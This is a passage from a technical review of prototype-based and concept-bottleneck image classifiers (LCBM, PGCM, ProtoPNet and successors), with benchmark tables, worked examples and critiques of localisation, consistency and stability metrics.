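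*ProtoLIP* (Zhu, Faust and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prototypes in the calculation when matching images with text. Each prototype collects evidence from the image patches, and the matching score is the sum of the prototypes' contributions. Each contribution is divided among the patches by weights that add up to 1, so the patches' contributions also add up exactly to the score. On 80 categories of everyday objects, the strongest evidence fell on the right object more often than it did for the underlying model (38.9% of the time, compared with 31.3%), but it still missed in most cases, so an exact sum evidently doesn't guarantee accurate localisation.

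### How LCBM performed

Jeon and colleagues compared LCBM with Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free CBM and with VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to identify the concepts in an image. Fitzpatrick17k is the skin disease dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Inclusion | mIoU | Drop after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 73.2% | 44.7% | 65.3% | 28.3% | 0.11 |
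| | VLG-CBM | 76.5% | 68.2% | 53.8% | 22.7% | 0.09 |
| | LCBM | 75.2% | 76.6% | 72.4% | 29.7% | 0.18 |
| ImageNet animals | Label-free CBM | 83.6% | 57.8% | 56.9% | 26.3% | 0.06 |
| | VLG-CBM | 84.2% | 75.7% | 54.8% | 23.8% | 0.01 |
| | LCBM | 83.6% | 76.1% | 82.4% | 28.6% | 0.10 |
| Stanford Cars | Label-free CBM | 70.2% | 59.3% | 38.3% | 18.2% | 0.04 |
| | VLG-CBM | 81.3% | 68.9% | 20.9% | 11.7% | 0.07 |
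| | LCBM | 79.3% | 65.5% | 71.6% | 30.4% | 0.16 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Label-free CBM | 47.7% | 46.8% | 86.6% | 35.3% | 0.16 |
| | VLG-CBM | 51.7% | 50.5% | 64.8% | 22.1% | 0.10 |
| | LCBM | 50.2% | 53.3% | 84.6% | 36.9% | 0.27 |

Precision is the share of a prediction's top contributing concepts that GPT-4o labels as present in the image. Inclusion is how often the highlighted area contains a point marked on the right part or lesion. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures the overlap between the highlighted area and a box around the part, as a share of the total area they cover. For the deletion test, Jeon and colleagues set all pixels inside the box to zero and measured how far the concept's score fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

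LCBM lost little accuracy. On CUB, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 78.3%, three points more than LCBM. VLG-CBM was slightly more accurate than LCBM on all four datasets, but its concepts were much less well localised, even though it uses an object detector. VLG-CBM uses the detector only to decide whether a concept is present, so it can learn to score that concept from any part of the image.

It is harder to say how much of LCBM's advantage comes from its prototypes, because LCBM trains its whole backbone on the combined loss, whereas the other models train only linear layers on a fixed backbone. The reported ablations also vary only the patch size and the two shortlist lengths, and none removes the prototypes or the localisation loss. An especially useful test would match influence directly to CLIP's patch scores, to show whether the prototypes improve on the scores they come from.

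### What the localisation figures measure

Inclusion and mIoU both rely on Grad-CAM. In LCBM, a concept's Grad-CAM map is the influence map V with its negative values removed, so LCBM, unlike its competitors, trains directly on the map that these measures use. Because the test photographs are new, good scores show that the training generalises, but they are not independent evidence that the concept depends on the part.

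LCBM's highlighted areas also seem to be larger than the label-free CBM's. Jeon and colleagues report the mIoU and how much of the annotated box the highlighted area covers, which together give a rough estimate of the area's size. On CUB, the area is about 1.2 times the size of the box for LCBM and 0.7 times for the label-free CBM. On the ImageNet animals, it is about 2.2 times for LCBM and just under 1 for the label-free CBM. A larger area is more likely to contain the marked point, which would explain why inclusion rose by 25 points on the animals but mIoU by only 2. The improvement on cars is more convincing, because mIoU rose from 18% to 30%.

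The deletion test is better evidence because it measures how the score changes when a part is removed from the image. LCBM's scores fell the most on all four datasets, but on CUB they were still, on average, 79% of their original value after the removal. Together with the average drop of 0.18, this implies a fall from about 0.85 to 0.68, so the typical concept still counted as present.

These numbers make LCBM look somewhat worse than it is, because a score of 0.5 on this scale means no evidence either way. Before conversion to this scale, the same fall removes more than half of the concept's raw score. Blacking out a box may also create evidence for a concept such as "black beak", since it puts a black rectangle where the beak was.

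### Do the prototypes match their patches?

Jeon and colleagues checked the prototypes separately from the concept scores. For each concept present in a photograph, they ranked the 49 cells by similarity to its prototype and looked for the first cell inside the annotated box. On birds, animals and cars, the best-matching cell was in the box for most prototypes. This is good evidence that the prototypes usually find the right part. It doesn't show that they find the right colour or pattern, because a "black beak" prototype that responds to every beak would also pass.

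Jeon and colleagues also started from the patches, taking the ten prototypes most similar to each marked part and checking whether any of their names mentioned that part. At least one name did for 66.5% of the marked points on CUB, 70.2% on the ImageNet animals and 84.0% on cars. They point out that the test rejects some suitable concepts, such as "solid orange feather" on an orange wing.

But allowing ten attempts makes the test lenient. If CUB's concepts were spread evenly over the 12 part words, ten random ones would include a given part about 58% of the time. The true figure depends on how many phrases each part has. Jeon and colleagues don't report a random baseline, so the 66.5% is hard to interpret.

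In a simpler experiment, they arranged four handwritten digits in a square and gave each digit a shortlist of three prototypes, one correct and two random. After training only on the combination of digits, most prototypes matched their own digit. This shows that step 3 can work if the correct concept is always on the shortlist, which depends on CLIP when the images are photographs.

### GPT-4o as the judge

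The precision figures depend on a lenient judge. Jeon and colleagues told GPT-4o not to be strict, to accept partial matches and to count a concept as present when in doubt. They also told it to check its answers against these instructions and revise any that didn't follow them. They justified the leniency by saying that inclusive judgements vary less between runs. But consistent judgements can still be wrong, and the leniency presumably raises every model's precision.

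GPT-4o also wrote the phrases and assigned them to the classes. If it recognises the species in a photograph, it may mark "black beak" as present because that species has one, even if the beak is out of view. The localisation tests also depend on GPT-4o, since they include only concepts that it marked as present.

Precision also depends on how well a model recognises the class, because Jeon and colleagues rank concepts by their contribution, which is the concept score multiplied by its weight for the class. Once a model has identified the right species, the class weights favour concepts typical of that species, whatever the image shows. The effect was large for LaBo, a CBM that uses CLIP similarities directly as its concept scores. Its precision on CUB fell from 72.8% with concepts ranked by contribution to 46.0% with concepts ranked by score. LCBM's fell less, from 76.6% to 67.5%. On the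 skin disease photographs, LaBo had the highest precision when concepts were ranked by score, with 53.7% to LCBM's 51.8%.

The most reassuring check leaves GPT-4o out. Jeon and colleagues repeated the comparison on CUB with human concept labels and the dataset's own part positions:

| Human annotations, CUB | Precision | Inclusion | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 23.7% | 59.8% | 29.7% |
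| VLG-CBM | 55.2% | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| LCBM | 62.8% | 75.8% | 35.4% |

LCBM still does best on every measure. Its precision is lower than in the GPT-4o test, but the two tests use different concept lists and CUB's labels are noisy, so the gap doesn't measure GPT-4o's error. The ranking looks sound, at least for birds, but the absolute precision is much less certain.

### Errors that start with CLIP

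CLIP's mistakes have a more direct effect because they enter training. If CLIP leaves "black beak" off the shortlist for a patch that shows one, the prototype can't receive any weight there. If CLIP regularly shortlists "black beak" for black heads, the prototype may learn black heads instead. The localisation loss would then pull the concept score towards the head, producing a map that is neat and stable but in the wrong place.

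Such mistakes are likely with fine details. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that CLIP had fairly low concept accuracy even when the models built on it classified well, and that it was poor at matching fine-grained concepts to the image. Cropping should help because a small patch contains less of the rest of the bird, but it doesn't remove the association with the species. A distinctive head can fill a 56-pixel patch and suggest features that lie outside it.

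Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that LCBM inherits CLIP's biases and aim to make it less dependent on CLIP in future work. One remedy in *Improving Concept Alignment* is to correct the concept scores with a small number of human-labelled examples per concept. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) aims to make models' concept alignment verifiable by grounding their concepts in prototypes.

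## PGCM: a table that pairs each prototype with its concepts

If LCBM has learned "black beak" from black heads, a user can only notice it by looking through photographs one at a time. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues propose a model (PGCM) meant to let people find such mistakes in the model itself. PGCM has a limited set of prototypes, each with a picture and a list of concepts, and every concept it predicts comes from these lists. A person can read the full set of pairs, called the concept alignment table, row by row to check whether each picture shows its concepts.

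PGCM learns which pictures stand for concepts that people have already chosen, so it doesn't discover the concepts themselves. Like the original CBM of Koh and colleagues, it needs training images with concept labels, although a vision-language model could supply the labels.

### From image parts to a class

PGCM makes a prediction in five steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into a fixed number of parts and masks everything outside each one. For faces, the parts are the skin, hair, lips and nose.
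2. An encoder turns each part into a vector z.
3. The prototype selector compares z with the vector eⱼ of every prototype and turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1: q(j) = exp(sim(z, eⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, eₖ)).
4. The concept decoder, a small network, gives each prototype a probability for every concept. PGCM averages these over the prototypes, using the selector's probabilities as weights, and rounds the result to yes or no.
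5. A task predictor receives the yes/no concepts of all the parts and predicts the class.

Suppose a toy model with three prototypes looks at one object in a scene:

| | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 | Prototype 3 | Average | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.65 | yes |
| cube | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.31 | no |

The score for "red" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.65. The task predictor's input indicates only that the object is red and not a cube, so it would be the same if the score for "red" were 0.99.

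Colamonaco and colleagues round the scores into what they call hard concepts to prevent concept leakage through graded values, though rounding does not fully prevent leakage with CUB's voted labels. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign and that a model can use it without losing accuracy or becoming harder to correct. If that is right, PGCM's rounding may be stricter than necessary.

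The task predictor can be a linear layer, but the experiments used a small multilayer network. A user can therefore see which concepts went into the prediction but can't read off how much each one contributed, as in the cuckoo example.

### Where the pictures come from

Each prototype starts as a learned vector, which an image decoder turns into a picture. Decoding alone would be risky because the vector could contain information that the picture doesn't show. For example, a prototype might look like an ordinary red ball while its vector also encodes "metal".

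PGCM prevents this by passing the picture back through the encoder that processes the image parts:

e′ⱼ = encoder(decoder(eⱼ)).

The selector and the concept decoder use only e′ⱼ. Whatever they know about the prototype must be somewhere in the pixels of its picture.

Decoded pictures can still be blurry or unrealistic, which is why decoders were dropped from ProtoPNet. So halfway through training, PGCM replaces each decoded picture with a real image part from the training set. These image parts stay fixed while the rest of the model keeps training, so their vectors can still change as the encoder changes. The encoder computes each PGCM prototype's vector from the displayed image part alone, whereas the patch feature of a projected ProtoPNet prototype may also reflect the rest of the photograph.

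PGCM replaces a prototype with the training part whose vector has the highest dot product with the prototype's. The paper calls this the closest part, but a long vector can have a higher dot product than a closer one. For a prototype at (1, 0), the dot product is 0.9 for a nearby part at (0.9, 0) and 2 for a more distant part at (2, 2). A replacement may therefore look rather different from the picture that the decoder had learned. The second half of training gives the concept decoder time to adapt.

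### What training rewards

PGCM's objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the image parts, their concept labels and the class together. Maximising the bound means maximising

log p(y | c) + Σᵢ ( E[log p(cᵢ | sᵢ)] + E[log p(xᵢ | sᵢ)] − KL(q(sᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ p(sᵢ)) ),

where y is the class, c contains the concepts of all parts, xᵢ is part i, cᵢ its concepts and sᵢ the prototype selected for it. E stands for the average over the selector's probabilities. In practice, Colamonaco and colleagues give the terms different weights.

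The first term rewards correct class predictions. As written, it uses the labelled concepts. During training, however, the researchers replaced each predicted concept with a correction 20% of the time, which implies that the task predictor mostly received predicted concepts. These replacements make a model more responsive to later corrections, and the researchers used them for the competing models too.

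The second term is higher when the selector chooses prototypes with the right concepts and the concept decoder gives prototypes the right lists. The third term rewards visual likeness and, apart from constants, equals the negative squared difference between the pixels of the part and those of the prototype's picture. The two terms can conflict, since a red ball in shadow may be closer in pixels to a brown ball than to a bright red one.

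The last term stops the selector from settling on one prototype too early. It compares the selector's probabilities with an even spread over all m prototypes, and equals log m minus the entropy of those probabilities. With three prototypes, the penalty is 1.10 when one prototype has all the probability, 0.30 when the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and zero when they are equal. PIP-Net's alignment loss has the opposite effect, because it pushes each patch towards a single prototype. PIP-Net's approach seems better for a table that people are supposed to read, since a prediction based on one row is much easier to follow than one based on an average of several.

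### One correction can change several concepts

A user who sees that the object in the toy example isn't red can overwrite that one concept, as in any CBM. The object then counts as neither red nor a cube. PGCM also allows a broader correction, which drops every prototype that has the wrong value for the corrected concept. Here that is prototype 1. The remaining probabilities, 0.2 and 0.1, become 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling:

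| | Before | After dropping prototype 1 |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.65, yes | 0.07, no |
| cube | 0.31, no | 0.80, yes |

The broader correction fixes two concepts at once if the object is a blue cube, but it introduces a new error if the object is a blue ball. Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which PGCM shares with other models that link concepts to each other.

A user can also correct the selector directly, by assigning a part to a particular prototype or ruling some prototypes out. This might suit someone who can see that two pictures don't match but isn't sure which concept is wrong.

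Colamonaco and colleagues corrected concepts in a random order and measured accuracy after each correction. They used the CUB bird dataset and two others. Each image in ColorMNIST+ contains two coloured handwritten digits, which are the concepts, and the task is to add them. CelebAMask-HQ (CelebA for short) contains celebrity faces, with attributes such as "blond hair" as concepts. The broader correction improved concept accuracy faster than ordinary corrections on ColorMNIST+ and especially on CUB, but ordinary corrections worked better on CelebA.

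The researchers attribute the difference to how strongly the concepts depend on each other. Knowing that someone's hair isn't blond reveals little about whether it is wavy. They also describe the digit concepts as weakly correlated, but only one of the ten digits can appear in each part, so confirming "8" rules out the other nine.

CUB is a special case. PGCM treats each bird photograph as a single part and has 350 prototypes for 200 species, fewer than two per species. Every photograph of a species has the same voted labels, so ruling out prototypes with the wrong crown colour narrows down the species. The remaining prototypes then supply the rest of its concepts. This probably explains much of the advantage on CUB. It also means that correcting the crown can change the wing concepts without new evidence about the wing. Saralajew and colleagues found the same reliance on species in other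 CBMs.

### Editing the table

Correcting a row of the table changes every later prediction that uses the row, while correcting a prediction helps with only one image. In an example from the conference slides by Colamonaco and colleagues, a row pairs a picture of a blue cylinder with the concepts "blue", "sphere", "big" and "rubber". The user can change "sphere" to "cylinder" or delete the row.

To test such repairs, the researchers deliberately damaged the labels of ColorMNIST+. In the training and validation sets, they relabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some prototypes then learned the wrong digit. The test labels stayed correct:

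| Repair, ColorMNIST+ | Concept accuracy before | Concept accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing wrong prototypes | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| Editing their concepts | 92.8% | 97.8% |

PGCM reached 99.2% when trained on clean labels, so editing recovered roughly three quarters of the loss. Editing may be better than removal because it keeps the picture available for matching, but the gap between the two repairs is no larger than the variation between runs, which was about a percentage point.

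Ordinary CBMs can't be repaired as directly. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that correcting every concept gave 99.8% accuracy in a model trained on clean labels. In a model trained with 40% label noise, the same corrections left accuracy below that of the clean model without corrections. The class layer had presumably adapted to noisy concepts and couldn't make full use of correct ones.

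The same problem could affect PGCM. Editing a row changes the concepts but not the task predictor, and the repair figures measure only concept accuracy, not whether PGCM also got better at adding the digits. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a repair that updates both the concept predictor and the class predictor. It uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing training data without retraining, to estimate how the model would have turned out without the faulty concept labels. That method requires someone to know which labels are wrong, whereas a PGCM user can start from a picture that doesn't match its list of concepts.

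Users can also add rows, using an image part from the dataset or a picture they made. The encoder and concept decoder then fill in the row's list of concepts, so a new row needs checking like any other. The repair experiment covered only removal and editing.

### Accuracy and the size of the table

Colamonaco and colleagues compared PGCM with an ordinary CBM and with two models that give the task predictor information beyond the concepts. A concept residual model (CRM) adds an unnamed vector, and a Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) selects a logical rule for each image. The concept scores are balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to images with and without the concept.

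| | Digits: concept | Digits: task | Faces: concept | Faces: task | CUB: concept | CUB: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 99.2% | – | 84.7% | – | 64.5% |
| CBM | 99.2% | 99.6% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 89.9% | 63.6% |
| CRM | 99.0% | 99.4% | 76.8% | 84.8% | 87.1% | 64.9% |
| CMR | 99.0% | 99.2% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 88.2% | 63.0% |
| PGCM | 99.2% | 99.7% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 90.0% | 63.4% |

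PGCM matches the CBM on digits and birds. On faces, its concept accuracy is 2.8 points lower and its task accuracy is one point lower. The drop in concept accuracy is much larger than the variation between the three runs. The bird (CUB) figures are comparable only with each other, because all these models used the same ResNet-18 embeddings and even the ordinary network reached 64.5%.

The number of prototypes probably explains part of this pattern. On CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, adding prototypes improved concept accuracy, and task accuracy rose with it. The best result came with 100 prototypes, which is close to the 96 possible combinations of three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials. For ColorMNIST+, which has ten digits in three colours, Colamonaco and colleagues used 30 prototypes, the same as the number of combinations.

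They don't comment on these numbers, but the design leads to numbers like these. Each row describes a complete part, so a table that covers every kind of object needs a row for each combination of properties. Adding a two-valued property, such as matt or shiny, would double the number of rows, while an ordinary CBM would need only one more neuron. This growth is limited on CUB, where voted labels leave at most 200 different combinations, but not on faces, where hair can be blond or brown, straight or wavy, with or without bangs. The 120 prototypes for faces have to cover such variety in four parts, which may be why PGCM loses accuracy there.

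Because PGCM averages rows, it can predict a combination of concepts that no row contains. Suppose the selector gives equal probability to the rows for a big red rubber cube, a big blue metal cube and a small red metal cube. "Big", "red" and "metal" each score about 0.67, so PGCM predicts a big red metal cube. This may be correct, but none of the three pictures shows such an object, so a user can't trace the prediction to a single row.

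A larger table also takes longer to check. With 350 prototypes and CUB's usual 112 concepts, the table has 39,200 entries. Colamonaco and colleagues recognise that more prototypes make the model harder to interpret.

### Does the table define "red"?

Colamonaco and colleagues define the meaning of a concept by the rows in which it is active. If only the prototypes with pictures x₁ and x₂ have the concept "red", then

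"red" is active ⇔ (looks like x₁) or (looks like x₂).

The researchers compare this pairing with the logician Alfred Tarski's account of meaning, which links the symbols of a language to things in a domain. The pictures for "brown hair" show several hairstyles, so the researchers conclude that the style doesn't matter. An ordinary CBM gives its user no comparable list of pictures.

But the table only records which *prototypes* are red. Whether a new object counts as red depends on whether it "looks like" one of them, which means being close to it in the encoder's feature space. That may differ from what a person would see as similar. Re-encoding ensures that the prototype's vector contains nothing absent from the picture, but not that the encoder used the part of the picture a person would notice. If x₁ is a shiny red ball, the encoder may match new objects to it by colour, by outline or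 by the highlight on the surface, and the row would look correct in each case.

Colamonaco and colleagues explain that a part must be "similar enough" to a prototype, but the selector has no such threshold and only compares prototypes with each other. Suppose an object has a similarity of 2 to a red prototype and 1 to a blue one. The red prototype gets a probability of 0.73. If the similarities are −5 and −6, it still gets 0.73, because only the difference matters. An object unlike anything in the table therefore still inherits the concepts of the prototypes it most resembles. On CLEVR-Hans3, the model needed an empty black prototype for cases where the scene contained no further object. PIP-Net, by contrast, can leave all its class scores near zero.

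Because prototypes compete, changing one row can change the meaning of concepts in other rows. Adding a green prototype with a similarity of 3 to the first object lowers the probability of the red prototype from 0.73 to 0.24, so "red" switches off even though neither the object nor the red picture has changed. This is desirable if the object is green, but it means that a user can't check "looks like x₁" by looking at x₁ alone. A user who edits the table should retest the model, including on concepts she didn't touch.

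PGCM gives a stronger guarantee about location than ProtoCBM and LCBM, which only encourage the right location during training. Its encoder receives only the masked part, so a score for "pointy nose" can't draw on pixels from the hair. The guarantee depends on the quality of the segmentation, and the mask itself can carry information, since the outline of a hair region reveals something about its length.

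This guarantee does not hold on CUB, because the whole photograph is one part. Colamonaco and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 to predict the species and the concepts, then gave PGCM that network's embeddings instead of the pixels. The image decoder reconstructs these embeddings, so re-encoding only guarantees that a prototype contains nothing beyond an embedding, which nobody can inspect by eye. After the swap, a user could still look at the training photograph that the embedding came from, but a photograph of a whole bird beside dozens of concepts does little to show what "striped wing" means in the model. The paper's example rows come from faces, digits and simple objects. Its bird results are evidence about accuracy and corrections, but they provide little evidence about whether people can verify what the concepts mean.

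### Nobody was asked to read it

In the lay summary of the ICML paper, Colamonaco and colleagues say that people can inspect the table and easily correct the model, but they report no study with participants. They themselves judge that the concepts are clearly recognisable in the example pictures. Hardly anyone would disagree about a handwritten 8 or a small yellow cube, but two careful readers might well disagree about "pale skin" or "pointy nose". It would be useful to know how often they do.

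*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) suggests that people can notice visible errors. Participants rated explanations with good, bad and mixed concepts and gave reasons for their ratings. They often said only that a good concept fitted, but for bad and mixed concepts they often described the specific problem, for example that a concept ignored whether a person was on the tracks or next to them. People who can do this should be able to spot a blue cylinder labelled "sphere", though finding one wrong row among hundreds is a different task from rating a single concept.

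The procedure in *Personalized Interpretability* would suit PGCM better than a yes or no for each row. Participants first decided whether a prototype's images belonged together. If not, they sorted the images into two concepts of their own or a leftover category, and then judged whether each new group was more consistent than the original. A PGCM row has only one picture, so a similar study would also have to show the new image parts that the selector assigns to it. If the selector assigns shiny balls of every colour to the row for the shiny red ball, a reader could see this from those parts but not from the table.

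## Tests of whether a prototype keeps its meaning

A prototype's picture is a useful guide to new images only if the regions that match it have something in common. Chen and colleagues claimed that in ProtoPNet they generally do. In their examples, the patches closest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those closest to another were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Later researchers tested the claim more strictly, first by altering the images and then by checking the matches against annotated body parts.

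### Moving a head to the stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They looked for pairs of patches that only the network, or only a person, would rate as similar.

To find patches that match for the network but not for a person, they took a correctly classified bird and a prototype that ProtoPNet had found in a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for faint noise that would move the match somewhere else, by maximising

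(average similarity at the new place) − (average similarity at the old place).

The search took 40 small steps and never changed a colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one example, ProtoPNet first matched a head prototype with the bird's head. With the noise added, the photograph looked the same to a person, but the prototype matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. ProtoPNet still predicted the correct species, but a user would have seen an absurd reason for it.

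Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works on 200 correctly classified photographs. They attacked the five strongest prototypes in each one and counted a success if at least one match moved. They also tried adversarial training, a standard defence in which the network trains on images with such noise added:

| | Attack succeeds | Accuracy on clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.5% | 75.8% |
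| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary training | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial training | 27.0% | 58.8% |

The defence helps a lot, but few people would accept a 20-point loss of accuracy for it. The attack's success rates are also hard to generalise from, because an attacker who needs only one of five prototypes has an easy task, and ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to fool a particular network. The experiment shows that ProtoPNet's similarity can differ from human judgements of similarity, but not how often this happens in ordinary photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't find the result very surprising, since such noise is a known weakness of neural networks.

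### Half the species in poor quality

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment simulates a problem that could more easily happen by accident. Saving a photograph as a JPEG file discards some detail and leaves faint artefacts. They picked 100 of the 200 CUB species at random and heavily compressed the photographs of those species, as if the training data had come from two sources. After training, they showed ProtoPNet both the compressed and the clean version of the same test photograph.

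People can barely tell the two versions apart. In the published examples, however, the similarity to the strongest prototype fell sharply once the artefacts were gone. The other scores didn't simply shrink in proportion either, so different prototypes came out on top. Accuracy collapsed too:

| Backbone | Same species compressed as in training | No compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
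| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

These averages understate the effect, because the two test sets differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species, about half of the total. Accuracy on those photographs must therefore have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to treat compression as a mark of these species, which is reasonable given the data. But the explanation still shows a wing next to a wing and does not indicate that the artefacts mattered.

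As a remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of 50%, so that compression no longer indicated the species. The similarities became much less erratic, though some of the problem remained. They warn that countermeasures reduce accuracy, but this one had little effect. On clean photographs, the three networks reached 76.3%, 77.7% and 76.3%, compared with 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% for ordinary ProtoPNets. However, someone has to suspect compression before they can apply the remedy. A difference in lighting or in the type of camera could have the same effect, and Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where a layperson can't easily see that a match is absurd.

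### Consistency and stability, step by step

Neither experiment gives the share of a network's prototypes that are unreliable. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* supplied a way to count them, using the body parts annotated in CUB:

1. For a prototype and a test photograph, find the best match and draw a box of 72 × 72 pixels around it.
2. List which of the 15 annotated parts lie inside the box.
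3. Repeat this for every test photograph of the prototype's own species.
4. Call the prototype consistent if some part is in the box in at least 80% of the photographs. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that pass.
5. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each photograph and make the list again. The stability score is the percentage of photographs in which the list stays exactly the same, averaged over the prototypes.

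Suppose a toy network has two prototypes for a species with ten test photographs:

| | Prototype A | Prototype B |
|---|---|---|
| Bill in the box | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wing in the box | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Consistent? | yes (0.9) | no (0.5) |
| Same list after noise | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

One of the two prototypes passes, so consistency is 50%. Stability is the average of 0.8 and 0.6, or 70%.

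Because of the threshold, a prototype that finds the wing in 79% of photographs counts the same as one that lands on parts at random. So a low consistency score doesn't mean that all the failing prototypes are useless. Some fail for reasons unrelated to the network. If the tail is out of view in a third of a species' photographs, a tail prototype will fail unless another part happens to fall in the box often enough.

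The bill, crown, forehead, eyes and throat are close together, which makes it easier for a head prototype to be consistent, because only one of these parts has to stay in the box. It is harder for the prototype to be stable, because a slight shift that leaves the throat outside the box changes the list of parts in the box.

With five convolutional backbones, between 15.1% and 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, and stability was between 53.8% and 60.4%. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo stayed on the head in nearly all photographs, while another moved between the wing, the belly and the feet. A paper that illustrated only the first would mislead readers about the network. These figures don't directly contradict Chen and colleagues, whose claim was about a prototype's nearest patches, whereas the consistency score includes every test photograph of the species, even those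 where the best match is weak.

### Why prototypes wander

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* traces part of the problem to ProtoPNet's negative class weights. In its example, a chipping sparrow prototype that tends to match the wing must not match the almost identical wing of the field sparrow.

The researchers therefore let each prototype count only towards its own species. With a ResNet-34 backbone, this raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%. They also trained the last feature map to keep the spatial layout of an earlier one, much as ProtoCBM does, which raised consistency to 70.6%. With both changes, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 84.0%. The initial 52.9% consistency was already well above the original ProtoPNet's 15.1% because they had changed the similarity function and added a loss that keeps a species' prototypes apart.

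They concluded that accuracy and the two scores generally rise together. Within ProtoPNet, species with more consistent prototypes were also easier to classify. However, their own results include clear exceptions when this pattern is used to choose between networks. Five ProtoTrees combined reached 87.2% accuracy with a consistency of only 16.8%, while a single TesNet, another descendant of ProtoPNet, reached 84.8% with a consistency of 63.1%. The backbones differ, but neither consistency score could have been predicted from accuracy.

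### Equal accuracy, worse prototypes

*OPAL* (Orthonormal Prototype Alignment Learning, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison. ProtoPNet's prototypes move around while the network trains, whereas OPAL fixes them in advance. Each class gets five output channels of its own, so CUB needs 1,000. OPAL turns a photograph into a class in four steps:

1. At every position of the feature grid, a softmax makes the 1,000 channel values add up to 1, so the channels compete for each position.
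2. Max pooling keeps the highest value of each channel and the position where it occurred.
3. OPAL scales the resulting list of 1,000 values to length 1.
4. It compares the list with a fixed anchor for each class, which has 1/√5 in that class's five entries and 0 everywhere else. The nearest anchor gives the prediction.

The anchors favor using all five channels. If a class's five entries have a combined length of r, their similarity to the anchor is r when all five are equal, but only r/√5, or about 0.45r, when only one is nonzero.

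Equal values don't guarantee that the five channels look at different places, however. The researchers measure this with a collapse score:

collapse = 1 − (number of different peak positions − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1).

If five prototypes peak in three different places, the collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 50%. OPAL's collapse averaged 1.7% on CUB with the softmax and 77.3% without it, so without the softmax most of a bird's prototypes peaked at the same spot. The consistency score doesn't penalize this, and five prototypes that all mark the head can all count as consistent.

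The researchers then removed the softmax and replaced max pooling with average pooling:

| CUB | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPAL | 85.6% | 50.5% | 75.9% |
| Without softmax and max pooling | 85.0% | 40.3% | 65.1% |

Someone who looked only at accuracy might well choose the simpler version and lose about ten points on both consistency and stability. Accuracy varies by about 0.2 points between runs, but the paper doesn't report the variation in consistency or stability, so the exact size of their drop is uncertain. Although the comparison covers only one pair of models on one dataset, it is enough to show that similar accuracy doesn't imply similar prototypes.

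### The 2026 scores on CUB

Tomczyk and colleagues compared their own network, IsoPartFormer, which encodes each part separately, with several networks built on vision transformers. One of them, by Zhijie Zhu and colleagues (2025), builds its prototypes directly from the features of a large pretrained model. The *OPAL* paper compares a different set of networks:

| Comparison | Network | Consistency | Stability |
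|---|---|---|---|
| Tomczyk and colleagues | ProtoPNet | 2.5% | 54.6% |
| | ProtoPFormer | 23.4% | 68.0% |
| | ProtoViT | 30.0% | 71.5% |
| | PDiscoFormer | 49.2% | 70.9% |
| | Zhijie Zhu and colleagues | 63.0% | 79.3% |
| | IsoPartFormer | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| *OPAL* | ProtoPNet | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| | PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| | LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% |
| | OPAL | 50.5% | 75.9% |

ProtoPNet has a consistency of 2.5% in one comparison and 28.3% in the other. Tomczyk and colleagues ran it on CaiT-XXS, a small vision transformer, whereas the higher figure matches the earlier result with ResNet-152. Scores therefore depend on the backbone as well as the prototype method, which makes it risky to compare rows from different papers. Backbones can also differ within one paper. The main version of IsoPartFormer uses a much larger transformer than the network by Zhijie Zhu and colleagues, so its lead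 of about five points in consistency may not come from its design. Its 14-point lead in stability is stronger evidence for the design, but it may also come from the larger transformer.

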